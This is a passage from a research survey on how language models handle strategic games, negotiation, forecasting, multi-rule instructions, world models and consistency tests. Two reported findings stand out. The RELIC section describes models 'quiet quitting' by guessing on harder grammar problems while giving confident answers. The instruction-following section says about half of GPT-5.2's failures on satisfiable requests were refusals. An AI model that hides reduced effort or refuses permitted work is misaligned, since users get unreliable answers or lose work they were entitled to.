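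Third, a forecaster has to assume that both sides can respond to each other. One side may be stronger, as when a rich firm can hold out longer in a price war than a poor one. But a plan shouldn't let one side watch and adapt while the other stands still, unless there is a reason for the difference.

### Doubling the prize for rock

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Suppose the loser pays the winner $1, except that a win with rock pays $2. These are a player's winnings in dollars:

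| Player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | +1 | 0 |

Rock wins an average of 33 cents a round against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time. But the opponent can see the same table, expect a player to favor rock, and play paper.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Here both players have to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side no move better than the rest. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the three moves earn:

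- rock: 2s − p
- paper: r − s
- scissors: p − 2r

The players are in identical positions, so each move must earn zero on average. That gives r = s and p = 2s, so the equilibrium is to play rock 1/4 of the time, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4. In the ordinary game each is 1/3, so doubling the prize for rock makes players choose rock less often and paper more often.

### Models that chase their own prize

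Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested the same logic with a simpler game. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row wants Top with Left or Bottom with Right, and Column wants the other two combinations. At the start, each player earns two units for a preferred outcome and one unit otherwise. Foster raised Row's prize for Top with Left first to four units and then to eight. In equilibrium Row still plays Top half the time, because Column's prizes haven't changed and an even split leaves Column with nothing to exploit. Column should lower the probability of Left from 1/2 to 1/4 and then to 1/8.

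Six models played both roles with reasoning on and no tools: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Each made 360 or 1,440 choices per game and role. When the prize was eight units, they chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time. In an earlier experiment, people chose it 96% of the time.

Choosing Top can be reasonable, since it is Row's better move whenever Column picks Left more than one time in eight. The inconsistency is between a model's choices in the two roles. GPT-6 Luna almost always chose Top as Row, yet as Column it chose Left 23.1% of the time, even though Left earns Column half as much as Right when Row plays Top. Nemotron chose Left 46.9% of the time because, as Column, it nearly always picked whichever move was listed first.

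Part of the problem is that models randomise poorly. When Foster told the models what probabilities to use, none followed them reliably without a tool. A random number generator largely fixed that, but most of the models still played in ways an opponent could exploit.

### Familiar games with new payoffs

Models have seen the standard versions of rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma many times in training, so Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the payoffs and labels. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4 (the last two with and without extended thinking), DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Each model played against copies of itself and simple programs, for 24 rounds in rock-paper-scissors and 16 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers repeated most games five times, but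 only twice when the model chose its move by majority vote.

In one version, the stake was three times as high when rock met paper. The method above gives an equilibrium of 3/5 scissors, 1/5 rock and 1/5 paper, which favours scissors, the only move the higher stake doesn't apply to. Georgousis and colleagues describe good play as leaning towards the higher rewards. That would suggest playing paper, which is the mistake the game ought to expose.

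Many of the models played each move about a third of the time. An opponent who noticed could play paper every round and win an average of 16 points over 24 rounds. Two copies that both play this way break even, as two perfect players would, so we can't tell from near-zero scores between models whether either found the equilibrium. When the researchers reversed which move beats which, Mistral Large became less consistent, and so did DeepSeek-R1 to a lesser extent, while the Claude 3.7 and 4 models held steady.

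In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Here each got 4 points if both cooperated and 2 if both defected, while a lone defector got 6 and the other player got 1. Defecting scores more in any single round, whatever the other player does. The altered version was a Stag Hunt, where each player got 6 points if both cooperated and a lone defector got only 4, so defecting against a cooperator scored less than cooperating.

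Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 scored the maximum of 96 in the Stag Hunt against copies of themselves. But they had also cooperated in every round of the original Prisoner's Dilemma, so they may not have been responding to the changed payoffs. DeepSeek-R1 averaged between 32 and 58 depending on the prompts, where 32 is the score each player gets if both always defect. Another version of the Prisoner's Dilemma changed only the labels, but its published scores don't fit its payoffs. Many models averaged 6 points a round against copies of themselves, although mutual cooperation gives each player 4.

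### How many steps ahead?

In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues estimated how deeply models think about an opponent. They had 22 models play 13 games, 30 times each. Their method assumes that a level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and each higher level responds to a mixture of the levels below it, with some noise. They estimated each model's average level from its choices.

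In the basic competitive game, OpenAI's o1 averaged a reasoning depth of 4.7, o3-mini 1.3 and DeepSeek-R1 less than 0.1. But DeepSeek-R1 scored at least 3.5 on all three cooperation games, so its depth depended heavily on the kind of game. Longer reasoning didn't consistently lead to better decisions.

These levels are hard to interpret in contests between rivals. The paper's example of a competitive game has no equilibrium in fixed moves, so a good player has to randomise and may look like a level-0 player who isn't thinking at all. A player at any level also assumes that everyone else thinks less deeply, so a high score is evidence of depth but not of treating the rival as an equal.

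### Reading an opponent, and being read

A poker player's bets carry information because the player chooses them after seeing the cards. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama-3.1-70B what its opponent might hold at 1,084 points in two-player poker. They compared its answers with two exact calculations, one based only on the cards and one that also took account of the opponent's actions. The model's estimates were slightly closer to the cards-only calculation. It gave the weakest hands a 17% chance when the right figure was 66%. Its estimates changed as play went on, but the changes were three to six times too large and had almost no correlation (about 0.06) with the strength of the evidence.

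The same model made a different mistake in simple repeated games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that its internal beliefs about the opponent changed by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. Both results come from an old model, and the two studies measured belief differently.

Even a correct belief about a rival helps only if the model acts on it. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five games with hidden information. At each decision they asked the model for a move and, in a separate call, for its belief about what the opponent was hiding. The models chose a best response to their stated belief 39 to 53% of the time, compared with 36 to 38% expected by chance. Kingston and colleagues note that the models may have held a different belief when choosing the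 move. Larger models might also do better. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* also reports a gap between reasoning and action, and its models lost to conventional poker programs.

An opponent can also learn from what a model reveals. In the game Chameleon, every player except the chameleon knows a secret, and those players try to identify the chameleon without giving the secret away. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2026) found that models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the chameleon but said so much that the chameleon could work out the secret. They won far less often than players following trivial strategies would. The models tried to catch the chameleon but didn't allow for it listening as carefully as they did.

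### Knowing what the other side wants

Bargaining tests whether a model can use what it knows about a rival. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of the reasoning model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. A deal had ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty, and each side had private priorities among them. In some conditions, one or both sides also got a ranked summary of the other's priorities. An informed seller could offer the quick delivery a buyer badly wants and ask for a higher price in return.

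Each condition had 100 negotiations. A deal's value to each side runs from 0, where that side would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Value to buyer | Value to seller | No deal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14 |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer by more than chance would explain, while the seller's loss was small enough to be chance. The informed models did understand the other side. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of what informed buyers had written about the seller's priorities was correct. But sellers tended to use the information to give buyers what they wanted, without getting much in return. The final price followed the first price mentioned much more closely than it followed how much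 either side cared about price.

Before every offer, both sides had to write down what they would give and what they wanted in return. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%.

Other bargaining experiments found that models responded poorly to the other side's position. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for an ideal bargainer. After losses from delay, they kept 66.2% of the possible value, compared with the ideal bargainer's 96.4%. *LLM Rationalis?* found that models opened at the extremes of the possible range whether they were in a strong or a weak position, and that better models didn't negotiate better.

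### A strike that never came

Models have to reason about real rivals without a payoff table. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduces BTF-2, a benchmark of 1,417 questions about events in late 2025. The agents could search only web pages saved when the questions were written, so they couldn't look up the answers. Claude Opus 4.6, at high reasoning effort, was the most accurate of the four agents tested.

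Expert human forecasters then examined 130 of its weakest forecasts. About half were its least accurate, and the rest were those on which it did worst compared with a stronger forecasting system the researchers had built. The experts judged most of the 130 to be good work that turned out badly. They found significant strategic errors in 24. In the most serious errors, the agent misjudged what political and business leaders stood to gain, or whether they would do what they had said.

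One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would begin a new national strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December. The union had started a two-week warning strike on 13 October, too early to count. Its president said the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". The agent gave a 72% chance of a new strike, and 75% when the researchers ran it again.

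At the same press conference, the president also said that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide what to do next. The agent noted this but left it out of its final reasoning. It also had information that the two sides had made progress on five of the union's seven demands. The union suspended the warning strike on 22 October and gave the government a month, and on 23 December they signed an agreement that included a 40% pay rise. The agent had treated a threat as a commitment. A threat is meant to get a response, and the union has no reason to carry it out if the government makes a good enough offer.

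The stronger system gave a 30% chance. It expected a pause for talks because the union usually allows one after a warning strike, and it noted that universities would soon close for Christmas. This reasoning is better evidence of an error than the outcome is, since events with a 72% chance fail to happen 28% of the time.

The agent made the opposite mistake about a Brazilian recycling bill that had stalled for years. It gave the bill a 30% chance of passing the lower house by the end of the year. Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, so its government had a strong reason to want the bill passed first, but none of the agent's 17 searches mentioned the summit. The bill passed 12 days before the summit opened.

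These cases show what kinds of errors an accurate agent still makes, but not how often it makes them. The experts didn't examine the other 1,287 forecasts, some of which may have been right for the wrong reasons. The questions are also disproportionately about politics.

### Swapped names and shares that total 100%

Researchers have rarely tested whether swapping two rivals' names also swaps a model's forecast, which is the least tested part of competitive symmetry. They could do this simply by asking for the chance that A beats B in one conversation and the chance that B beats A in another. Paleka and colleagues came closest with their negation check, but they asked whether an event would *not* happen and did not swap two rivals.

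Tests that ask models to judge rather than forecast suggest that the order of the options matters. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared two versions of a chatbot's answer, then did so again with the positions swapped. A consistent judge would reverse its choice of A or B and keep any ties. The models failed to do this 31.4% of the time on average, and the best model failed 24.4% of the time. In Foster's game with equal prizes, the three commercial models playing Row chose the first move listed in at least 348 of 360 cases.

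*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of prompts in which one country commits a crime under international law against another. The prompts in each pair were identical except that the attacker and the victim were swapped. Seven open models, with reasoning off or low, answered 5,600 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated how differently they treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. All seven were less even-handed about countries in conflict or political tension than about fictional or uncontroversial ones. The gap in ratings between these two groups ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma-4-31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

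The evidence on whether models make rivals' chances add up to 100% is more favourable, but it comes from easier tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) checked questions on which exactly one outcome could happen, such as which team would win a championship, and most models did very well. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four models for the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each of 104 matches. A model can easily make the three numbers total 100% when it gives them together, just as GPT-OSS-120B became coherent when it answered all its stock questions at once. A harder test would ask about each team or company in a separate conversation, and there seems to be no published test of this kind for market shares.

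A swap test for forecasts would need more care than the one for legal judgements. Abboud and colleagues could exchange the countries because the law applies equally to both, but an army's size affects who wins a war. The test should change only the order of the names in the question and leave each side's strengths unchanged.

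## Why do models break rules that they can state?

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) describes asking ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight in chess. ChatGPT correctly answered that a queen can't jump over any piece, but in a game that a reader sent him, it then jumped a queen over another piece. The models that explained an elastic collision correctly and still chose the wrong outcome made the same kind of mistake.

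Researchers have several explanations for why models break rules they can state. A model may do too little work before it answers, or it may have too many rules to follow at once. It may have learned shortcuts that usually give the right answer without learning how the system works. Or it may write several answers separately, with nothing to connect them. These explanations overlap, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

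### Too little computation before answering

In the scheduling tests, the models that probably reasoned before answering did better than those that didn't. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits of Reasoning* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) proves that in one setting a few written notes can take a model from nearly always failing to never failing.

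Researchers invented a language whose texts are rows of coloured symbols. Behind each row is a hidden family tree in which every parent has the same number of children and no child has the same colour as its parent. The row shows only the youngest generation. A row is valid if some colouring of the hidden ancestors could have produced it.

Suppose there are three colours and each parent has four children. If one child is red and another is blue, the parent must be green. The four children include both available colours seven times out of eight, so the visible row usually determines the parents' colours, and often the grandparents' too. Suppose the colours determined for four hidden siblings include red, blue and green. No colour is left for their parent, so the row is invalid, even though each group of four visible symbols is valid on its own.

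A model writes the row from left to right. If it can see only its most recent output, it can keep each stretch consistent with the one before but can't see the earlier stretches that have already fixed colours higher up the tree. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that when families are large enough relative to the number of colours, such a model almost always writes an invalid row, even if it can see the whole previous main branch.

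The notes that solve the problem list the current position and the colours of its ancestors, up to the top of the tree. For a row of 4,096 symbols, they take only 14 tokens. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on three-colour rows of that length almost never wrote a valid row when they could see only a short stretch and kept no notes. Those that kept notes almost always did.

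This is only indirect evidence about commercial models. The transformers without notes failed because they couldn't access the start of their own output, whereas a current language model can usually access an entire schedule. The researchers also chose what the notes should contain and added them to the training data, while a chatbot has to choose what to write down.

Extra computation also doesn't always help. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, gave more than 100 model variants a row of identical symbols and asked how many there were. Each model counted exactly up to some length, then abruptly began giving round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when they were far off. Reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens as their plain counterparts, but they could count only slightly further, and sometimes less far.

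Dai and Fan conclude that the models count using a limited number of internal states. In Gemma 3 27B, an internal signal rose in step with the count until the model's first error, at 27 symbols, and then lost its pattern. These specific limits probably don't carry over to schedules, where names and times make it easier to keep one's place. But the result suggests that a model can lose track of a quantity while reading and not recover it by reasoning longer.

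### Too many rules at once

In the same study, GPT-5.4 mini made more counting errors when it also had to answer a reasoning or coding question, and the increase was larger than when irrelevant code of the same length was added instead. This suggests that the tasks compete for some limited capacity.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested how well 15 models follow rules as the number of rules grows. Each prompt asked for a text that followed between 1 and 12 rules, drawn from 36 types. One asked for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and including the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program checked whether the text followed each rule.

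With k rules, the share of rules that the models followed was close to:

72% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

Each extra rule lowered the rate at which models followed every rule by about 8% of its previous value. With eight rules, the models followed each one about 41% of the time, but they followed all eight in only 5.7% of texts. If following one rule were independent of following the others, they would have followed all eight less than 0.1% of the time. The actual rate is presumably higher because a few models did much better than the average. Within a single model, breaking one rule was only weakly related to breaking another, except mainly for rules that depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences.

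| Model | Rules followed (%) | Texts that followed every rule (%) | Number of rules at which most texts failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8 | 64.2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0 | 49.6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1 | 39.4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6 | 31.6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0 | 18.8 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4 | 12.4 | 2 |

Token limits and refusals contributed to these failures, as did load. Some reasoning models ran out of tokens before they finished. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked tenth with a limit of 4,096 tokens and second with a limit of 16,384. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro started failing most texts at five rules instead of three. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's failures on satisfiable requests were refusals.

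Telling models to plan first made no consistent difference. Models could handle one or two more rules when given a second pass to correct the text, or five attempts instead of one. The gain from five attempts was only about two fifths of what it would have been if the attempts were independent, because a model tended to fail the same requests each time.

Vasileva also wrote 444 requests that no text could satisfy, to see which rules the models would drop. When a request banned a letter and also required words containing it, the models included the words at least 73% of the time and avoided the letter at most 7% of the time. When a request banned digits but also called for numbers, they usually left out the digits. Across all the impossible requests, they avoided a forbidden word 92.7% of the time but met an exact word count only 3.2% of the time, though they were bad at exact counts even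 when the request was possible. In general, the models kept rules they could follow by making one decision, and the rules they dropped first were those that required a running count.

These rules are arbitrary restrictions on text and don't describe a system. A person asked to mention a telephone without using the letter "e" might also decide that mentioning it matters more than the rule. The rules were also mostly independent, whereas moving one task in a schedule can break the timing of several others. Such dependence may be why feasibility in the *WorldTravel* trips fell faster than independent errors would explain.

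### Reasoning less as problems grow

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task in which the rules do depend on one another. They gave models an invented grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. In a tiny grammar, a sentence might be an A followed by a B, where A is "t43 t51" and B is "t66 t72". That grammar can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". The real grammars had up to 500 rules that combine parts, like the sentence rule in this example, and the strings had up to 50 symbols.

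In tests run in April and May 2025, OpenAI's o3 was 70.4% accurate, GPT-4.1 mini 63.4%, o4-mini 59.2% and GPT-4.1 53.9%. Guessing would score 50%, and every model was close to that on the largest grammars.

The length of the models' reasoning peaked early, at around a tenth of the limit, and then fell as the strings got longer. It should have kept rising, because a standard method for this task needs work that grows with the cube of the string's length. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings the models often tried to derive the string from the rules, but on longer ones they mostly guessed from superficial features. One model correctly rejected a string, but only because it lacked a symbol that didn't appear in the grammar either.

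OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so Petty and colleagues infer from its length that these models also switched to guessing. They call this "quiet quitting" because a user sees only a confident yes or no. The explanation that models do too little computation therefore needs refining, since these models had plenty of room for more reasoning but used less of it on harder problems. Newer models may behave differently, but it would still be useful to compare the length of a model's reasoning with the work a problem requires.

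### Shortcuts in place of the system

A model can also learn to predict a system's behaviour without learning how the system works. Many researchers use the term "world model" for a representation of a system's state and how that state changes. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for world models that uses taxi rides in Manhattan.

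Transformers were trained to predict the next direction in journeys written as lists of directions, such as north, east, east. Their training data included no map. Some models learned from the shortest routes between two intersections, some from slightly varied versions of these routes, and some from random walks. All of them gave a legal next turn almost every time.

Legal next steps are weak evidence that a model has learned a system's rules, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, will almost always make a legal move if the columns are tall enough. The researchers therefore tested whether a model allowed the same continuations after two routes that had reached the same point and shared a final destination. They also forced the models to take legal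 detours partway through a journey.

| Training routes | Same continuations from the same place (%) | Valid journeys, no detours (%) | Detour at 1% of turns (%) | Detour at 10% (%) | Detour at 50% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Varied shortest | 5 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random | 50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by the directions. Even the map from the model trained on random routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

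In this study, the two models trained on efficient routes had no coherent map, and their performance collapsed when they met a detour. The usual summary extends this finding to all the models, but the one trained on random routes coped well with detours despite its faulty map. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) suggests that this is because its training included a wider variety of possible next steps. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a model trained on computer-generated games passed both the consistency tests and the detours, while one trained on championship games failed.

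Vafa and colleagues also tested language models of the time on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every one. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 21% for treating the two sets alike.

### Orbits without gravity

A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. Kepler could predict planets' positions from geometric patterns. Newton's laws explained those patterns and also applied to many other problems. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly.

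Researchers tested what the transformer had learned by giving it new tasks with little data, reasoning that a learner with few examples has to fall back on its own assumptions. If the transformer assumed Newtonian mechanics, it should treat two orbits with the same masses, relative positions and velocities the same way in every new task. They trained it further on 100 small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on those quantities. It often treated nearly identical systems differently and very different ones alike.

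Next they trained it to predict the force on a planet and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law is:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. The same search recovered the correct law every time from a model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

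A model trained to predict Othello moves showed what the shortcuts may look like. When researchers then trained it to draw the board, its drawings often had pieces of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The model had kept enough of the board to predict the next move, which was all its original training had rewarded.

Different training can produce better results. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a transformer needs help to learn the Newtonian model from such data. It helps to have the transformer predict positions as continuous numbers, which keep nearby points close together, instead of choosing among thousands of separate labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

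The orbit model also differs from a chatbot in that it had never read a physics book. It shows that near-perfect prediction isn't evidence of knowing the law. Whether a model that can recite the law will use it is a separate question. Some language models did worse when names were scrambled or payoffs were altered, which suggests that they too relied partly on familiar patterns.

### Answers that share no record

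The remaining explanation is that a model can't make its answers to related questions agree when it gives them in separate conversations. This requires no defect in how the model represents the world. GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts became coherent once it gave them together.

The coloured rows have the same problem. Each stretch is valid alone, but the stretches conflict because nothing carries the earlier commitments forward. Gaitonde and colleagues compare this to a program whose individual functions compile but which doesn't work as a whole. Their result on notes also suggests that a shared record can be short if it contains the right things. In travel planning, a spending ledger was enough to keep most five-day trips within budget.

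Researchers have tested this explanation more directly than the others. When they gave models the missing record, the models made fewer errors. But a missing record can't explain an error within a single answer when the model has all the relevant information. In FinBalance, several models wrote the right entries and then the wrong totals in the same response. ChatGPT moved its queen over another piece in a chess game whose moves were all in the conversation.

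### Do language models have usable world models?

Marcus thinks most of these failures happen because language models lack world models, which he defines as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some part of the world. A conventional chess program has one, because it stores which piece is on each square and updates the record after every move. Without one, he argues, language models can imitate well-known openings but get lost in the middle of a game. He cites the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who got o3 to make illegal moves after four and six moves. Marcus also beat Grok 3 at noughts and crosses, played with the letters y and z, and it kept playing after it had lost. In Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (December 2025), he was still arguing that world models are key to artificial general intelligence.

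In an early reply, *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argues that people don't have tidy world models either, only messy habits of thought that come close to the formal ideal when they work well. On this view, a ridiculous mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks some special faculty.

The planning results give Alexander's side much better evidence than it had in 2022. Imitating familiar text is a poor explanation for valid plans with hundreds of steps, particularly when scrambling the names cost Gemini 3.1 Pro so little. Marcus's claim that language models never form a proper world model of anything is too strong, given these results and the Othello experiments. (He does mention an earlier Othello result as the one solid case he knows of.)

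Marcus's narrower claim, that the models' world models aren't dependable, is better supported. He accepts that a world model can be incomplete but says it must be trustworthy. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about a third of the planning tasks, and GPT-5 still did worse when names were scrambled.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a world model. A reasoning model can write down where every block is and update the list as it goes, which gives it a persistent record in the text rather than inside the network. Someone who counts written notes can accept the planning results as evidence of a world model, while someone who requires an internal one can say that the notes make up for its absence. For a person who needs a workable schedule, it matters most that the list stays correct.

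One experiment that could separate the two views is to interrupt a plan halfway, replace the model's next step with a legal but unusual one, and let the model continue. A model that tracks the state should recover, as the taxi model trained on random routes did, while a model that relies on familiar sequences should fail quickly. Scrambling the names doesn't test this, because the usual pattern of the solution stays the same.

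Another test would be to reach the same position by two different sequences of moves and ask which moves are now legal. Marcus's view predicts that the answers will often differ, even when the model can state the rules. Changing the model's notes would help show where it keeps track of the position. If a researcher moved one block in the written list and the later steps followed the change, the model would be using its notes to track the blocks. If the later steps ignored the change, the model would be tracking the blocks some other way, or not at all.

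## How can a test catch structural errors?

A test can ask a model about the same position reached by two different sequences of moves. This requires no answer key, because the two answers only have to agree. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalizes this method. The general version uses a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between the correct answers. If a model's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

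Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person, by checking whether it gives equal ratings to positions that must be equally good. Nobody can say exactly how good a given position is, but if a player has only one legal move, the position is worth the same before and after it. Rotating or mirroring the board also changes nothing when there are no pawns and no castling. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 200,000 positions without pawns, turning the board changed the rating by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. A program that searched for large disagreements found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so random sampling can miss most of the rare errors.

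The method also works on judgements. GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when Fluri and colleagues made that defendant's criminal record worse.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose correct output is unknown or hard to get. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The models broke the 36 relations 18% of the time on average, but some of those failures were false alarms, because a rewording meant to preserve a sentence's meaning can change it.

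### Relations that come from theorems

A tester who invents relations one at a time may miss the one that the model breaks. Andrews proposes starting from theorems that supply a set of checks, which choices or forecasts pass if and only if some consistent set of beliefs or preferences could have produced them. De Finetti's theorem supplies such checks for probabilities, and the arbitrage profit measures how badly the forecasts fail. Afriat's theorem supplies them for purchases.

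Suppose a model has $10 a week to spend on apples and loaves. In the first week apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and it buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. In the second week the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each week it could have bought the other week's basket for $8. It therefore preferred the first basket in one week and the second basket in the other, and no fixed preferences in which more is better can explain both choices. A standard index measures the size of this contradiction by how far the budgets must shrink before it disappears. The index is 1 for perfectly consistent choices and 0.8 here, because each rejected basket cost 80% of the money spent.

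Andrews reports that Chen, Liu and others gave GPT-3.5 this kind of test in 2023 and found averages above 0.997. Their tests used only two goods and few budgets, though, and contradictions are easier to find with more of both. A third theorem, by Echenique and Saito, covers beliefs and preferences together, and Andrews found no study that had applied it to language models.

### Sixteen questions about a league

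A test along these lines has seven steps:

1. Write the structure as relations that a program can check, and include only those that always hold.
2. Generate fresh cases, with invented names and random numbers.
3. Ask linked questions in separate sessions, with the same role and instructions each time.
4. Add reworded copies, and copies with the rivals' names swapped.
5. Add impossible cases, each paired with a similar possible one.
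6. Repeat some questions word for word to see how much the answers vary.
7. Report violations of each relation beside accuracy.

For a four-team league, a program can randomly assign each team a strength, simulate some past seasons and show the model only the results. The tester then asks the model for the chance that each team beats each of the others, which covers all six matches in both orders, and for each team's expected wins. Asking these 16 questions in three wordings, with five repeats of each, takes 240 calls per league.

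The prompt should state that draws are impossible and that every match is on neutral ground. Football fixtures usually list the home team first, so swapping the names could otherwise change which team is playing at home.

The program checks that the two teams' chances of winning each match sum to 1, and that a team's expected wins equal the sum of its chances of winning its three matches. If a model favours A over B and B over C, the program shouldn't require it to favour A over C. It would be odd for C to be favoured over A, but it is possible, as in rock-paper-scissors.

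These answers are invented to show the calculation:

| Match | First team beats second | Second team beats first | Sum | First team's chance, averaged over both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 1.04 | 0.60 |
| A–C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| A–D | 0.84 | 0.24 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| B–C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| B–D | 0.70 | 0.34 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| C–D | 0.66 | 0.38 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

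The last column averages the first answer with 1 minus the second. Adding up each team's chances gives the wins that the match forecasts imply, to compare with the (also invented) wins that the model stated:

| Team | Expected wins, stated | Expected wins, from the matches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.30 | 2.10 | +0.20 |
| B | 1.55 | 1.63 | −0.08 |
| C | 1.35 | 1.39 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.88 | −0.08 |

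The stated wins sum to 6 and meet every other condition on win totals, so a test of wins alone would miss the error in A's total, which the linked questions reveal. Averaging the two answers for each match didn't cause the error, because even adding up the higher answer for each of A's matches gives only 2.16 wins.

Every match sum is at least 1. The model may lean towards whichever team comes first or towards "yes". Asking for the chance that A *loses* to B would help to separate the two, because a lean towards "yes" would also raise that answer, while a lean towards the first name would lower it.

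### Tolerances and noise

How many of the six matches fail depends on the tolerance. If any gap counts, five fail. Under the threshold that Paleka and colleagues used, two fail, B–C and A–D. Fluri and colleagues counted a forecast as a strong violation only if the gap exceeded 0.2, and none of the six meets that threshold. A tester should choose the tolerance before seeing the answers and report the gaps themselves, which here average 0.05. Some tolerance is necessary because rounding to whole percentages can alone create a gap of 0.01.

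Noise is harder to account for. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that required calls to software tools. At temperature 0, at most 2.7% of tasks changed between pass and fail across ten identical runs. Trivial changes to the prompt, such as removing extra spaces or adding a label, barely moved average accuracy but changed which tasks each model passed. The typical variation between wordings was 11 to 58 times the variation between identical runs.

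A tester who measured noise only by repeating questions would therefore mistake almost any effect of wording for an effect of swapping names. A fair test compares the swap gap with the gap between two wordings that keep the names in the same order, much as *SCHEDBench* compared its changes with random re-renderings.

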